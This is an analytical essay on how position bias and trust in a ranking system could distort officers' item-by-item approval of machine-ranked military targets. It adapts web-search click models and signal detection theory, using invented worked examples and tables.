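# Position bias in clicks and in item-by-item approval of targets

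## Choosing one item from a list and ruling on every item

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list on how people respond to that item. In the best-known example, people click a web search result more often when it appears near the top of the page than when it appears further down. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines and other ranking systems, have worked on the effect for about two decades, mostly in tasks where a person wants one good item and may ignore the rest. An officer who reviews a machine-ranked list of military targets, by contrast, may have to approve or reject every one. Such lists already exist. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's Maven Smart System helps staff to develop and prioritise targets for ground fires. Evidence that position affects clicks does not establish that it affects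 approvals in the same way.

### A list of 20 targets

In an invented example, software uses drone footage, intercepted calls and old reports to list 20 buildings that may be weapons stores. It scores each building and sorts the list from highest score to lowest. Each entry has a file of images and reports that takes several minutes to read. Sixteen of the buildings are weapons stores. The other four are a bakery and three homes, but nobody on the staff knows which four these are.

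On Monday one surveillance drone is free, and an officer has to pick a building for it to watch from a list of 20. She opens the file on number 1 and finds the images blurred, opens number 2 and likes it better, looks briefly at number 3, and picks number 2. She never opens the other 17 files, and her instructions don't require her to.

The same list then goes to a second officer, who must approve or reject each building as a target for attack. He cannot submit the list until he has ruled on all 20, so he also rules on number 17, which the first officer never noticed.

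In a choose-one task, a person picks one item, or a few, from a list and need not respond to the others, whereas in item-by-item approval the person must approve or reject every item separately.

### How an item's place could affect the response

Officers may pick number 1 more often than number 12 because the software ranks targets well and the file on number 1 is stronger, so a difference in pick rates alone is not evidence of position bias. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would have to show the same building, with the same file, in twelfth place to half of a large group of officers and in first place to the other half. Any difference in how often the two halves picked or approved it would be position bias.

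Writers on search use "position bias" in two senses. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, reports the broad sense, a tendency to interact with higher-ranked items regardless of their relevance. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) uses the term more narrowly, to mean that people are more likely to examine higher-ranked items, and gives the effect of trust a separate name. The broad sense fits target review better, because the first question is whether an item's position changes the ruling on it at all, and the narrow sense already includes one explanation of why it would.

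That explanation is limited attention, which leads people to look at lower items less often or less carefully. An item's examination probability is the chance that a person considers the evidence on it at a given position. For Monday's officer, it was close to 1 at the top of the list and zero at number 17, so she has no view of number 17.

Trust in the ranker affects how officers judge the files they do read. A person who trusts the ranker takes a high rank as evidence that the item is good. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, called the resulting pattern of clicks "trust bias". *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) separates an item's real relevance from its perceived relevance. Someone who trusts the ranking is more likely to see a top item as relevant, even when the displayed information suggests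 otherwise. In the invented case, an officer might mistake a blurred photograph of a long shed for a weapons store if it were ranked number 1, but recognise it as a shed at number 19.

Such trust can be reasonable. In Ma's model, the searcher knows that rank carries information about relevance and uses it sensibly. An officer whose software is usually right would also lose evidence by ignoring the ranking. But the army has asked him to check the software, and to the extent that he bases his approval on rank, he repeats the software's judgement instead of testing it. A target can also rank high because it is very important, whether or not the evidence for it is good, a complication that web search mostly lacks. An officer who reads "top priority" as "almost certainly a weapons store" then draws a conclusion that the ranking doesn't support.

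Tiredness and trust in the ranker both favour the top of an ordinary search page, where the best-ranked result is also the one people usually see first. In target review, the priority displayed for an item can differ from its place in the order the officer follows. He might start at the bottom of the list, or the software might show him one building at a time in random order, with "priority 3 of 20" in a corner of the screen. Any effect of tiredness follows the order of review, while trust follows the displayed rank, so an army that shuffles the order but still displays the priority addresses only the bias from tiredness.

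An officer's approval rate is also a poor measure of how well he judges targets. Suppose two officers each approve 15 of the 20 buildings. The first approves 15 of the 16 real weapons stores and correctly rejects the bakery and the three homes. The second approves 12 weapons stores and three of the four civilian buildings. That is 75% of the valid targets and 75% of the invalid ones, so his rulings don't separate the two groups. He lacks discrimination, which is the ability to tell valid items from invalid ones. Discrimination differs from the approval threshold, which is how much evidence a reviewer demands before approving. An officer with a high threshold may approve very few buildings and still pick the wrong ones.

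### Four differences between the tasks

Items in a choose-one task compete for picks. If 100 officers did Monday's job, they would make 100 picks, an average of five per building, and every extra pick for number 1 would mean one fewer for some other building. A perfectly good file at number 9 can end up with no picks because a slightly better one is at number 2. For this reason, Joachims and colleagues argued that a click should be interpreted relative to the order of the results and the other results on the page, not as an absolute endorsement. If the same 100 officers did Tuesday's job, they would make 2,000 rulings, and every building could get 100 approvals, or none, because approving one building doesn't prevent an officer from approving another. Neighbouring files may still affect a ruling. One very clear file can make the next one look thin, which is a context effect, a change in the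 judgement of one item caused by the quality of the items seen around it.

A person choosing one item may also stop early. In Ma's model, each look takes time or effort, and the searcher can stop whenever she likes and take either the best item found so far or something outside the list. It can then be rational to leave 17 files unopened, because once number 2 is good enough, further reading takes time and may gain nothing. Tuesday's officer must rule on every file, and nothing he learns about number 2 settles the case of number 17. If he is short of time, he can only read less of each file, or stop reading and go on pressing buttons. Either way he responds to every file, so his lack of attention will not show up as missing responses.

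The tasks also differ in what happens when an officer says nothing about a building. In Monday's task, a building that the officer does not pick stays unwatched, as it would after a "no", but the officer may not have decided against it. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), which deals with library ebooks that nobody opens, makes the general point that what looks like a lack of preference is often a lack of exposure. In target review, the outcome depends on the procedure. A building may stay off the strike list until an officer signs for it, or it may go forward unless somebody objects before a deadline.

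The default is the probability that an item is approved when nobody has examined it. The procedure sets the default if the officer gives no answer, but his own habits set it if he answers without reading the file. The default is near 1 for an officer who approves whatever he has no time to read, even if the official procedure requires a signature on every target, and near 0 for one who rejects whatever he has not read.

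Mistakes also differ in how easily they can be corrected. A searcher who opens a useless page can go back and pick another link, and if Monday's officer has sent the drone to the wrong building, she can send it somewhere else in the afternoon. A wrong approval on Tuesday may kill the people in the bakery. A wrong rejection can also lead to deaths if somebody uses the weapons, though the staff can at least reopen the file. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warns that AI errors can lead to civilians being misidentified as targets even with humans in the loop, and notes that commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify independently. Such stakes probably make officers more careful to some degree, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list an opposing risk, that staff may cross-check less because they believe the system has already cross-checked everything.

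### Three response formats

A third format lies between Monday's and Tuesday's, and it is easy to mistake for item-by-item approval. Survey researchers have thought about it the most, because they have to decide how a questionnaire should present a list.

The simplest format asks respondents to choose one option. Others ask them to tick all the options that apply, or to answer yes or no to each one. Survey researchers call the yes-or-no version "forced choice", a phrase that in other fields often means having to choose one option over another. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, explain why the tick-list and the yes-or-no version may set people different tasks. Respondents selecting from a tick-list can tick the first few options that seem reasonable and move on, whereas yes-or-no questions require them to commit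 to an answer on every option. A blank on a tick-list may mean that the option does not apply, that the respondent is undecided, or that the respondent overlooked it. In the yes-or-no version, respondents can answer "no" explicitly, so a blank is only a missing answer.

A tick-list resembles item-by-item approval in that a person may tick as many options as they like, so the options need not compete. It also resembles a choose-one task, because the person can stop early and blanks usually count as "no".

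This distinction matters for the design of a review screen, because some screens let the officer finish without ruling on each building. If Tuesday's officer had 20 tick-boxes and a single button marked "approve selected", he could tick four boxes near the top, press the button and leave 16 buildings without any ruling, even though a description of the procedure might say that a human reviews every target. If all 20 boxes were already ticked and he could untick the doubtful ones, doing nothing would approve the whole list, including the bakery.

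A yes-or-no screen requires an answer for every item, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads each one. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes two ways respondents can answer without much thought. One is satisficing, or settling for a response that is merely good enough. The other is acquiescence, the tendency to endorse any assertion regardless of its content. Both can happen on a review screen. An officer could press "approve" 20 times in 20 seconds, and the log would record 20 separate human decisions.

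Smyth and colleagues argue that ruling on every item should work better, because having to commit to an answer would push people to consider each option more deeply. That is plausible for a survey option of a few words, which a respondent can hardly answer without reading it. But a target file takes minutes to read and only a second to rule on, so it is much easier to answer without reading.

### Why a click finding may not carry over

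Which causes of the click pattern would still apply when someone rules on every item instead of choosing one, and what approval gradient would each produce? The approval gradient is the change in approval rate from the top of the list to the bottom.

There are decent reasons to expect some position bias in item-by-item approval, since officers also get tired, run short of time and may trust a machine that has usually been right. But a click pattern also depends on the rules of the task. On Monday, when the officer had to choose one building, limited attention pushed the choice towards the top of the list because she was never going to pick a building whose file she had not opened. On Tuesday, the officer has to rule on every building, including those whose files he has not read. If he rejects the unread ones, approvals become less common further down the list, as clicks do. If he approves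 them, the approval rate may stay level or even rise.

Trust in the ranker could still produce position bias when an officer rules on every target, since he only has to see the rank and believe in it. But he may instead trust the whole list, because the software selected even the building ranked 20th, perhaps over several hundred others. That kind of trust would raise approvals at every position and might leave no difference in approval rates by rank.

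An approval rate that is level down the list would therefore be hard to interpret. It could come from an officer who reads all 20 files with equal care or from one who approves everything unread, and the two would differ greatly in how well they tell valid targets from invalid ones. A steep gradient in clicks is also ambiguous. Where both mechanisms favour the top, a click log alone is not enough to determine how much each contributes, and the forecast for approvals depends on that split.

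## Models of why people click higher-ranked results

A click model is a formula for the chance that a person clicks an item at a given position in a list. Search companies use these models to correct for position bias when they use clicks to judge which results are good. Each model is based on an assumed cause of position bias, and some of these causes make sense only for people who want one item and can leave once they have it.

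### Looking at an item and liking it

In the examination model, a person clicks a result if they look at it and it appeals to them. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, set the model out as a product of two probabilities, which in simpler notation is

$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k \times a$$

Here the examination probability $\theta_k$ is the chance that a person examines the item at position $k$, whatever the item is. The item's appeal $a$ is the chance that a person who examines it wants it, regardless of its position.

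Suppose 40% of the people who look at a result click it. If everyone looks at position 1 and a quarter of people look at position 8, the result gets 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 10 in eighth. The whole drop comes from fewer people looking at position 8. Dividing the 10 clicks by 0.25, the share of people who look, gives 40 again. Researchers call this correction inverse propensity scoring.

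$\theta_k$ is hard to estimate because better results usually rank higher. Chapelle and Zhang note that the effect of position can be separated from quality only if the same result has appeared in different positions.

### Reading down and stopping

In the cascade model, a person starts at the top, considers each result in turn, clicks the first one that appeals and leaves. To click number 3 they must first have passed over numbers 1 and 2, so

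$$P(\text{click on item } k) = (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_{k-1}) \times a_k$$

If people read results from the top and leave after their first click, and each of three results appeals to half of the people who read it, then 50% of people click the first, 25% click the second, 12.5% click the third and 12.5% click nothing. The third gets the fewest clicks because most people have left before they reach it, not because they are tired or trust the ranking.

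An item's chance of a click also depends on the appeal of the results above it. A third-place result with an appeal of 0.5 has a 2% chance of a click (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5) if the two results above it each have an appeal of 0.8, and about a 40% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) if they each have an appeal of 0.1. The examination model gives the same figure in both cases because the position is the same.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested these ideas by altering the rankings of a major search engine. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), a thesis that describes the test in detail, reports that some users saw two neighbouring results swapped, such as the first and second or the ninth and tenth. The researchers then used over 100,000 data sets to check how well four hypotheses predicted the change in clicks: no effect of position, indiscriminate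 clicking on the top result by some people, a simple decay of attention, as in the examination model, and the cascade.

The cascade model did best overall, and the examination model did barely better than assuming no position bias. The cascade model's advantage was all at the top of the page. It predicted swaps of the first and second results very well and swaps of the second and third well, but from the fourth result down it did worse than assuming no bias. Craswell and Taylor thought that position had little effect at the lower ranks and that clicks there were too rare to predict well. The thesis suggests another explanation, that the model fits people who want one particular website, which is usually near the top, and fits poorly when people need several documents. If so, the model did best where the search was closest to choosing a single result.

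The hypothesis that people click the top result indiscriminately also explained the data poorly. Of the hypotheses tested, it most resembles approving a target without reading its file. But a searcher gains nothing by clicking blindly, whereas an officer with 20 compulsory rulings and too little time can finish his list by approving targets unread. The result is therefore weak evidence that officers would not do so.

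Even searchers don't follow the cascade model exactly. *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search* (Guo, Liu and Wang, 2009) set out to extend single-click models to searches with several clicks. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes other departures from the model on a site where customers look for professionals to contact. Some customers left partway down the list without contacting anyone, and a few scrolled back up. Even when customers had scrolled a long way, contacts were much rarer at lower positions, whereas a strict cascade would put the contact at the last item viewed.

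Chapelle and Zhang relaxed the cascade model by allowing a person to click a result, find it disappointing and return to the list. Anyone still unsatisfied goes on to the next result with a fixed probability, and otherwise gives up. They fitted this model to logs from 58 million search sessions, and it predicted click rates in the first position better than the examination and cascade models did. The best value for the probability of going on was 0.9, which means about 39% of people who found nothing satisfactory would reach the tenth result. An officer who must rule on every building could similarly run out of patience with the files.

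### Trust as a rate of error

In the examination and cascade models, a person who looks at an item judges it equally well at any position. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) dropped that assumption because an earlier eye-tracking study had suggested that people favour higher results even among those they have looked at. It added two parameters for each position $k$. For a person who has examined the item at that position, $e^+_k$ is the chance of a click if the item is relevant, and $e^-_k$ is the chance of a click if it is not.

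$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k \times \begin{cases} e^+_k & \text{if the item is relevant} \\ e^-_k & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

Setting $e^+_k$ to 1 and $e^-_k$ to 0 at every position gives back the examination model, in which people who look never make mistakes.

If "click" means "approve", $e^-_1$ is a false-approval rate. Suppose the bakery is number 1 on the list of 20 buildings. Then $e^-_1$ is the share of officers who, having looked at its file, approve it anyway. Because the rate covers only officers who looked, it doesn't depend on stopping early or on what happens to unread files.

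*Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) used simulated searchers and set $e^-_k$ to 0.65 divided by the position number for the first ten positions. With those values, 65 of every 100 officers who examined the bakery would approve it in first place, 13 in fifth, and six or seven in tenth. These values are simulation settings, and nobody measured them in a review task. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* reports simulations with first-place values of 0.65 and 0.35, chosen to resemble Agarwal and colleagues' findings.

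Agarwal and colleagues used two weeks of search logs from Gmail and Google Drive, with five or six results per search. Their estimate of $e^+_k$ at every position was close to its value in first place, so people rarely missed a relevant document once they had looked at it, even low on the list. Their estimate of $e^-_k$ was much higher near the top, so people's errors were mostly accepting irrelevant documents there. If officers behaved the same way, trust in the ranker would mainly add wrong approvals among the highest-ranked targets.

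The trust-bias model also fitted the logs better than the examination model, by 3% to 5% on a standard measure of fit. Its estimated examination probabilities at lower positions were higher, which suggests that some of the inattention estimated under the examination model was an effect of trust.

This division between attention and trust may not be reliable. The documents had no relevance labels, so the researchers had to estimate relevance from the documents' features at the same time as they estimated attention and trust. Shuffling the results would not have solved this, because it yields only one average click rate per position, and the model has three unknowns at each position ($\theta_k$, $e^+_k$ and $e^-_k$). The problem is easier in a review experiment, because an experimenter can plant items known to be bad and count how many people approve them after reading the file.

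People put less thought into a click than into an approval. Chapelle and Zhang point out that searchers can't see a page's content until they click, so they have to decide from the title and a short extract. An officer deciding whether to approve a building as a target should already have read its file, and may rely less on its rank because he has more evidence.

### A base rate of clicks that relevance does not explain

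*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* puts the trust-bias model into a shorter form. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that an item is relevant. Then, as *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* shows,

$$P(\text{click}) = \alpha_k \gamma + \beta_k$$

where $\alpha_k = \theta_k(e^+_k - e^-_k)$ and $\beta_k = \theta_k e^-_k$. Mathematicians call this an affine relationship, a straight line that need not pass through zero. The term $\beta_k$ is the click rate that even a worthless item gets at position $k$. The slope, $\alpha_k$, is how much the click rate rises when the item is relevant.

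This example uses the simulated values above and assumes that $e^+_k$ is 0.98 at every position, and that 100% of people examine number 1 but only 40% examine number 5. In first place $\beta_1$ is 0.65 and $\alpha_1$ is 0.33. In fifth place $\beta_5$ is 0.052 and $\alpha_5$ is 0.34. The slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_5$ are almost equal, but for different reasons. Most people never look at number 5, but those who do are good at telling relevant items from irrelevant ones, since 98% of them click a relevant item and only 13% click an irrelevant one. Everyone looks at number 1, but they are much worse at telling the two apart there, since 98% click a relevant item and 65% click an irrelevant one.

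Dividing by the examination probability can't correct trust bias. With the same numbers, a relevant item gets 2.5 times as many clicks in first place as in fifth, while an irrelevant item gets 12.5 times as many, so no single weight for each position corrects both. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* proves more generally that reweighting clicks cannot remove trust bias unless $e^+_k$ and $e^-_k$ change in the same proportion from one position to the next. Subtracting $\beta_k$ first and then dividing by $\alpha_k$ corrects the bias.

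Despite its name, the "trust bias" formula can also describe clicks that don't depend on trust in the ranker. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) notes that the same equation covers ordinary position effects and items that never appear on the page, as well as trust. The term $e^-_k$ is only an error rate that varies with position, so it would fall in the same way if people grew stricter as they read down a list for reasons unrelated to the ranker.

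### What the formulas need from the task

The cascade model depends most on a choose-one task, because its entire gradient comes from people stopping once they click. If everyone had to respond to every item, the three equally appealing results would get 50% each instead of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The cascade model was also the best explanation Craswell and Taylor found for clicks on the first few ranks, where the click gradient is best known. The clicks on those ranks therefore give little reason to expect a gradient in approvals.

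Competition between items is harder to remove, because the examination and trust-bias formulas have no term for it. If everyone examines two results and each appeals to 80% of people, the examination model predicts an average of 1.6 clicks per search. That was impossible in the Gmail and Drive logs, because the list of results disappeared at the first click. Agarwal and colleagues also discarded every search without a click, including those where people looked at the results and wanted none of them. Their estimates of attention and trust must therefore include some of the effect of results competing for a single click. The formula is better suited to item-by-item approval, where a person can approve more than one item, than to these logs.

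All three models also count a lack of response as a "no", so an unexamined item has a click probability of zero. A formula for approvals would need to replace that zero with the approval value an item gets by default when there is no response.

### Borrowed assumptions in a film menu

Assumptions from web search can fail even when the task is still to choose one item. Streaming services such as Netflix show films in carousels, which are rows that a viewer can swipe sideways, each with a title such as a genre. Researchers had mostly borrowed their models of carousel users from web search. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, checked the assumptions in those models against recordings of where 87 people looked and what they clicked. Participants picked one film from each screen of ten rows of 15 films, and the analysis covered 2,375 screens.

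The assumptions about attention matched participants' behavior poorly. An existing carousel model assumed that viewers read a row's title before looking at any of its films, but participants looked at the first film in the top row on 91% of screens and at that row's title on only 26%. After a swipe, attention decreased from right to left, possibly because the swipe button was on the right. Before participants clicked a film that was not at the right-hand edge, they had almost always looked at films to its right as well, which people who stop at the first satisfying item would not do.

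The examination model also failed. The rows were in random order, so films in row 1 should have been about as appealing as films in row 6. But participants who looked at the second film in row 1 clicked it 3.9% of the time, while those who looked at the second film in row 6 clicked it 1.3% of the time. For the third film, the figures were 3.3% and 1.5%. The differences in the other three columns tested were not statistically significant. Kang and colleagues describe the pattern as very similar to trust bias.

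Competition could also explain the gap. Participants could pick only one film per screen, and those who reached row 6 had probably seen a couple of dozen others on the way, so each film they looked at was less likely to be their pick. Chance may also have contributed, because every participant saw the same 30 screens. Each position therefore held only 30 different films, and a few unusually attractive ones in row 1 could account for some of the gap. Asking viewers to say yes or no to every film would remove the competition, and reshuffling the films for each viewer would keep the same films from always appearing in row 1. If row 1 still got more yeses from people who had looked at the films, trust would be a much stronger explanation.

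## Approval rates that limited attention and trust in the ranker each predict

In the click models, an unread item counts as a "no", so a formula for approvals needs an extra term for the files an officer rules on without opening. The formulas and predictions below are original derivations, not published findings. They combine the examination model of clicks with signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. The figures in the worked examples are invented, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size.

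### Limited attention and unread files

Let $\theta_k$ be the examination probability at position $k$, as before. Let $a$ be the chance that the officer approves a building after examining its file, and let $d$ be the default, the chance that he approves it without examining the file. Then

$$P(\text{approve}) = \theta_k\, a + (1-\theta_k)\, d$$

The first term covers the files he reads and the second covers the files he doesn't. Clicks are the case $d = 0$.

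Suppose the examination probability falls from 0.95 at the top of the list to 0.40 at the bottom. When the officer reads a file, he approves 90% of valid targets and 20% of invalid ones, wherever they are on the list. If he approves everything he hasn't read, a valid target at the bottom has a 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.96 chance of approval. The table gives the results for that habit and two others.

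| Ruling on unread files | Valid, top | Valid, bottom | Invalid, top | Invalid, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all ($d=0$) | 85.5% | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Approves half ($d=0.5$) | 88% | 66% | 21.5% | 38% |
| Approves all ($d=1$) | 90.5% | 96% | 24% | 68% |

The same loss of attention makes an officer's approvals fall if he rejects unread files and rise if he approves them. If he decides unread files by coin toss, approvals of valid targets fall and approvals of invalid ones rise. Rearranging the formula as $d + \theta_k(a-d)$ shows why. An officer who reads almost nothing approves at close to the default rate $d$, and the more he reads, the closer he gets to $a$. Further down the list, approvals therefore fall when $a$ is above $d$ and rise when it is below.

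The gap between the approval rates of valid and invalid targets shrinks from 66.5 percentage points at the top of the list to 28 at the bottom. These figures are the same in all three rows because the default adds the same amount to both rates. Limited attention therefore weakens discrimination between valid and invalid targets lower down the list, even when approval rates go up.

The default determines which mistakes the officer makes. Suppose he gave all 20 buildings on Tuesday's list the attention he gives the bottom one. With a default of 0, he would approve, on average, about 6 of the 16 weapons stores and 0.3 of the four civilian buildings. With a default of 1, he would approve about 15 of the weapons stores and 2.7 of the civilian buildings.

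He might also guess, approving unread files about as often as he approves the ones he reads. On a list where 80% of the buildings at every position are weapons stores, his approval rate then stays at 76% from top to bottom, while the share of invalid targets that he approves rises from 23% to 54%. A supervisor who looked only at approval rates could not tell that he had stopped reading most of the files near the bottom.

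An officer's default may depend on what he thinks he is looking for. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. The model includes a "quitting threshold", the time a person will search before answering that the target is absent. Anyone who gives up answers "no", which amounts to a default of 0. An officer who searches a file for proof of weapons might do the same. But if his instructions are to look for reasons to spare a building, giving up means approving it. Two equally impatient officers could therefore produce opposite gradients because their orders were worded differently.

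The formula assumes that an officer either reads a file fully or not at all, but an officer in a hurry may skim. Skimming would probably make him worse at judging the files he opens, which would further narrow the gap in approval rates between valid and invalid targets.

### Trust in the ranker as a lower threshold

Trust needs a different model because it can affect even an officer who reads every file carefully. Suppose he gives each file a score for how strongly it suggests a weapons store. Weapons stores score higher on average than bakeries, but some leave few traces, and some bakeries receive many vans at night, so the two sets of scores overlap. He approves every building that scores above his approval threshold.

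Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain this kind of judgement with the example of a person who looks at the morning sky and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. Some skies look the same whether or not rain follows. If she drives whenever there is a cloud, she will hardly ever get wet, but she will also drive on many dry days. As long as the skies look alike, she can't reduce one mistake without making more of the other.

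Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell the two groups apart from where they set their threshold. In the simplest version, the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and discrimination is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Its symbol is $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is unrelated to the default $d$. Discrimination depends on the quality of the files and the officer's skill at reading them, while the officer is free to choose the threshold.

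Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formulas for the best threshold. Put together, and with scores measured from the midpoint between the two averages, they are

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(U \times \frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the officer's estimate, before he opens the file, of the probability that the building is a valid target, and $U$ is the harm from a wrong approval divided by the harm from a wrong rejection. An officer who trusts the ranker has a higher $p$ for a building near the top of the list, so he needs less evidence from its file to approve it.

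In an example where $d'$ is 1.5, valid targets score 0.75 on average and invalid ones −0.75, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the officer believes that 90% of the buildings at the top are valid, his best threshold there is $\ln(1/9)/1.5$, or −1.46. If he believes that 50% are valid at the bottom, his best threshold there is 0. He then approves 98.7% of valid targets and 76.3% of invalid ones at the top, compared with 77.3% and 22.7% at the bottom.

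An officer who studied every file could still approve three-quarters of the invalid buildings at the top of the list. He might notice that the bakery's file contains little evidence and approve the target anyway, because he requires less evidence for a building ranked first.

For the trusting officer, the gap in approval rates between valid and invalid targets is 22 points at the top of the list and 55 at the bottom, whereas with limited attention the gap was narrowest at the bottom. The trusting officer discriminates equally well at both ends, but the gap is narrower at the top because an approval rate already near 100% has little room to rise. Researchers avoid this problem by converting both approval rates to z-scores and subtracting one from the other, which gives $d'$. For the trusting officer, $d'$ is 1.5 at both ends. For the inattentive officer, it falls from 1.9 at the top to 1.0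 at the bottom if he rejects unread files, and from 2.0 to 1.3 if he approves them.

An officer might instead trust the whole list and believe that 90% of the buildings at every rank are valid. He would then approve 98.7% of valid targets and 76.3% of invalid ones regardless of rank, so his approvals would show no position bias. He would also wrongly approve far more buildings at the bottom of the list than the officer who trusted only the top.

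### The cost of a wrong approval

Treating a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad is a strange assumption for a decision about an attack. The next table keeps the same beliefs and $d'$ and changes only how bad a wrong approval is relative to a wrong rejection.

| Relative cost of a wrong approval | Valid, top | Valid, bottom | Invalid, top | Invalid, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 99.8% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 49.3% |
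| Equal | 98.7% | 77.3% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Nine times | 77.3% | 23.7% | 22.7% | 1.3% |

Trust mainly changes the approval rate for invalid targets when wrong approvals have minor consequences, and the rate for valid targets when the consequences are serious. The Gmail and Google Drive logs that Agarwal and colleagues studied seem to fit the first case, since a wrong click wastes only a second or two. People rarely missed a relevant document at any position but clicked irrelevant ones much more often near the top. An officer who is very afraid of killing civilians could trust the ranker just as much and show it mostly by rejecting genuine weapons stores near the bottom of the list. The click evidence is therefore a poor guide to which mistakes trust would cause in target review.

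Caution doesn't remove the bias, because a change in $U$ moves the top and bottom thresholds by the same amount and leaves them 1.46 apart in every row. Meyer and Kuchar make the same point about alarms, where the best difference between a person's thresholds with and without an alert depends only on how informative the alert is.

### How far expectations move people's thresholds

There is good evidence that expectations can change people's thresholds without changing their discrimination. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a condition in which targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials and one in which they appeared in about half. People demanded more evidence when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is a very large effect. The difference in discrimination was 0.13, with an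 interval that included zero.

The true shift may be smaller, since less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Targets also appeared in only 2% to 5% of trials in most of the rare-target conditions, far less often than on a list where validity falls from 90% to 50%. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but an officer may not find out what was in a building for weeks, if at all.

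People in those experiments mostly faced one rate of targets over many trials, whereas a ranked list changes the officer's expectation with each building. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports a test closer to the officer's situation. Participants tried to detect barely noticeable tactile stimuli after being told how likely a stimulus was. In one study, 39 participants got this information before every trial, and in the other, 43 got it once per block of 12. In both, the average threshold was 0.21 lower when a stimulus was likely. People can evidently adjust from one item to the next when told how likely a target is, although not by much in this task.

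The worked example probably exaggerates the adjustment, because in it the officer moves his threshold the full optimal distance. Meyer and Kuchar review studies of inspection, medical images and military target detection in which people moved their thresholds too little, a tendency known as "sluggish beta". If the officer moved his threshold only half as far at the top of the list, he would approve 93% of valid targets there and 49% of invalid ones, instead of 99% and 76%.

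The same review describes the opposite mistake, in which participants kept responding to warnings that had no relation to the state of the system. People seem to rely too little on good aids and too much on useless ones. An officer might therefore adjust his threshold by about the same amount whether the software ranks targets well or badly.

People learn something about an aid's quality as they use it. Knocton varied the number of false alarms from a target recognition system in an underwater mine-detection task. Among participants who had not been told the false alarm rate, the number of false alarms affected their bias towards answering yes or no.

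### When it is rational to use the rank

A perfectly rational officer would also demand less evidence for a highly ranked building. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes this point about a person who works with a yes-or-no alarm. Because the alarm carries information, the best policy is to use a lower threshold when it sounds and a higher one when it doesn't.

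Suppose 90 of 100 buildings from the top of such lists are valid targets. An officer who considers wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally bad, and who uses the rank, makes about 8.8 mistakes (7.6 wrong approvals and 1.2 wrong rejections). If he ignores the rank and keeps his threshold at 0, he makes about 22.7 (2.3 wrong approvals and 20.4 wrong rejections). Using the rank cuts his mistakes by more than half but more than triples the number of civilian buildings he approves. On these figures, using the rank is better unless a wrong approval is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If it is nine times as bad, the best threshold is 0 at the top of the list and stricter at the bottom.

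An officer who approved all 100 buildings without reading the files would make 10 mistakes, barely more than the 8.8 that the trusting officer makes after reading all of them. An officer can use the rank rationally and still catch only a quarter of the software's errors, which matters if the purpose of the review is to catch them.

The rank also has to be as informative as he thinks. If he believes that 90% of the top buildings are valid but only half are, he makes 39 mistakes per 100, compared with 23 if he ignores the rank. If the displayed priority reflects military importance, he has no reason to lower his threshold.

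### Counting the same evidence twice

Even an accurate ranking can mislead an officer if it is based on evidence he is about to read himself. Suppose half of all candidate buildings are weapons stores. A photograph of one candidate shows crates under a tarpaulin, which photographs of weapons stores are nine times as likely to show as photographs of other buildings. On that evidence alone, the building has a 90% chance of being a valid target.

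The software ranked the building using only this photograph, and 90% of entries at that rank are valid. The officer therefore starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Then he opens the file, sees the crates and multiplies the odds by nine again, which gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%. The correct probability is still 90%, because the rank already accounted for the crates. If he requires 95% certainty before he approves a strike, he will approve a building that he should have rejected.

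If the software had relied on an intercepted call that he never saw, and the call had been equally strong and independent evidence, 98.8% would have been correct. Whether he should count the rank as evidence in addition to the file depends on how much the two overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the error as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration, and notes that it does no harm when the sources are independent.

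Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out the correct weights in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They treat evidence as separate clues and define the overlap, $\lambda$, as the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. When person and machine are equally well informed, each source's evidence, measured in log-odds, should get a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$. This weight is 1 if they share no clues and 1/2 if they share all of them. In the photograph example, giving each source a weight of 1/2 brings the odds back to 9 to 1.

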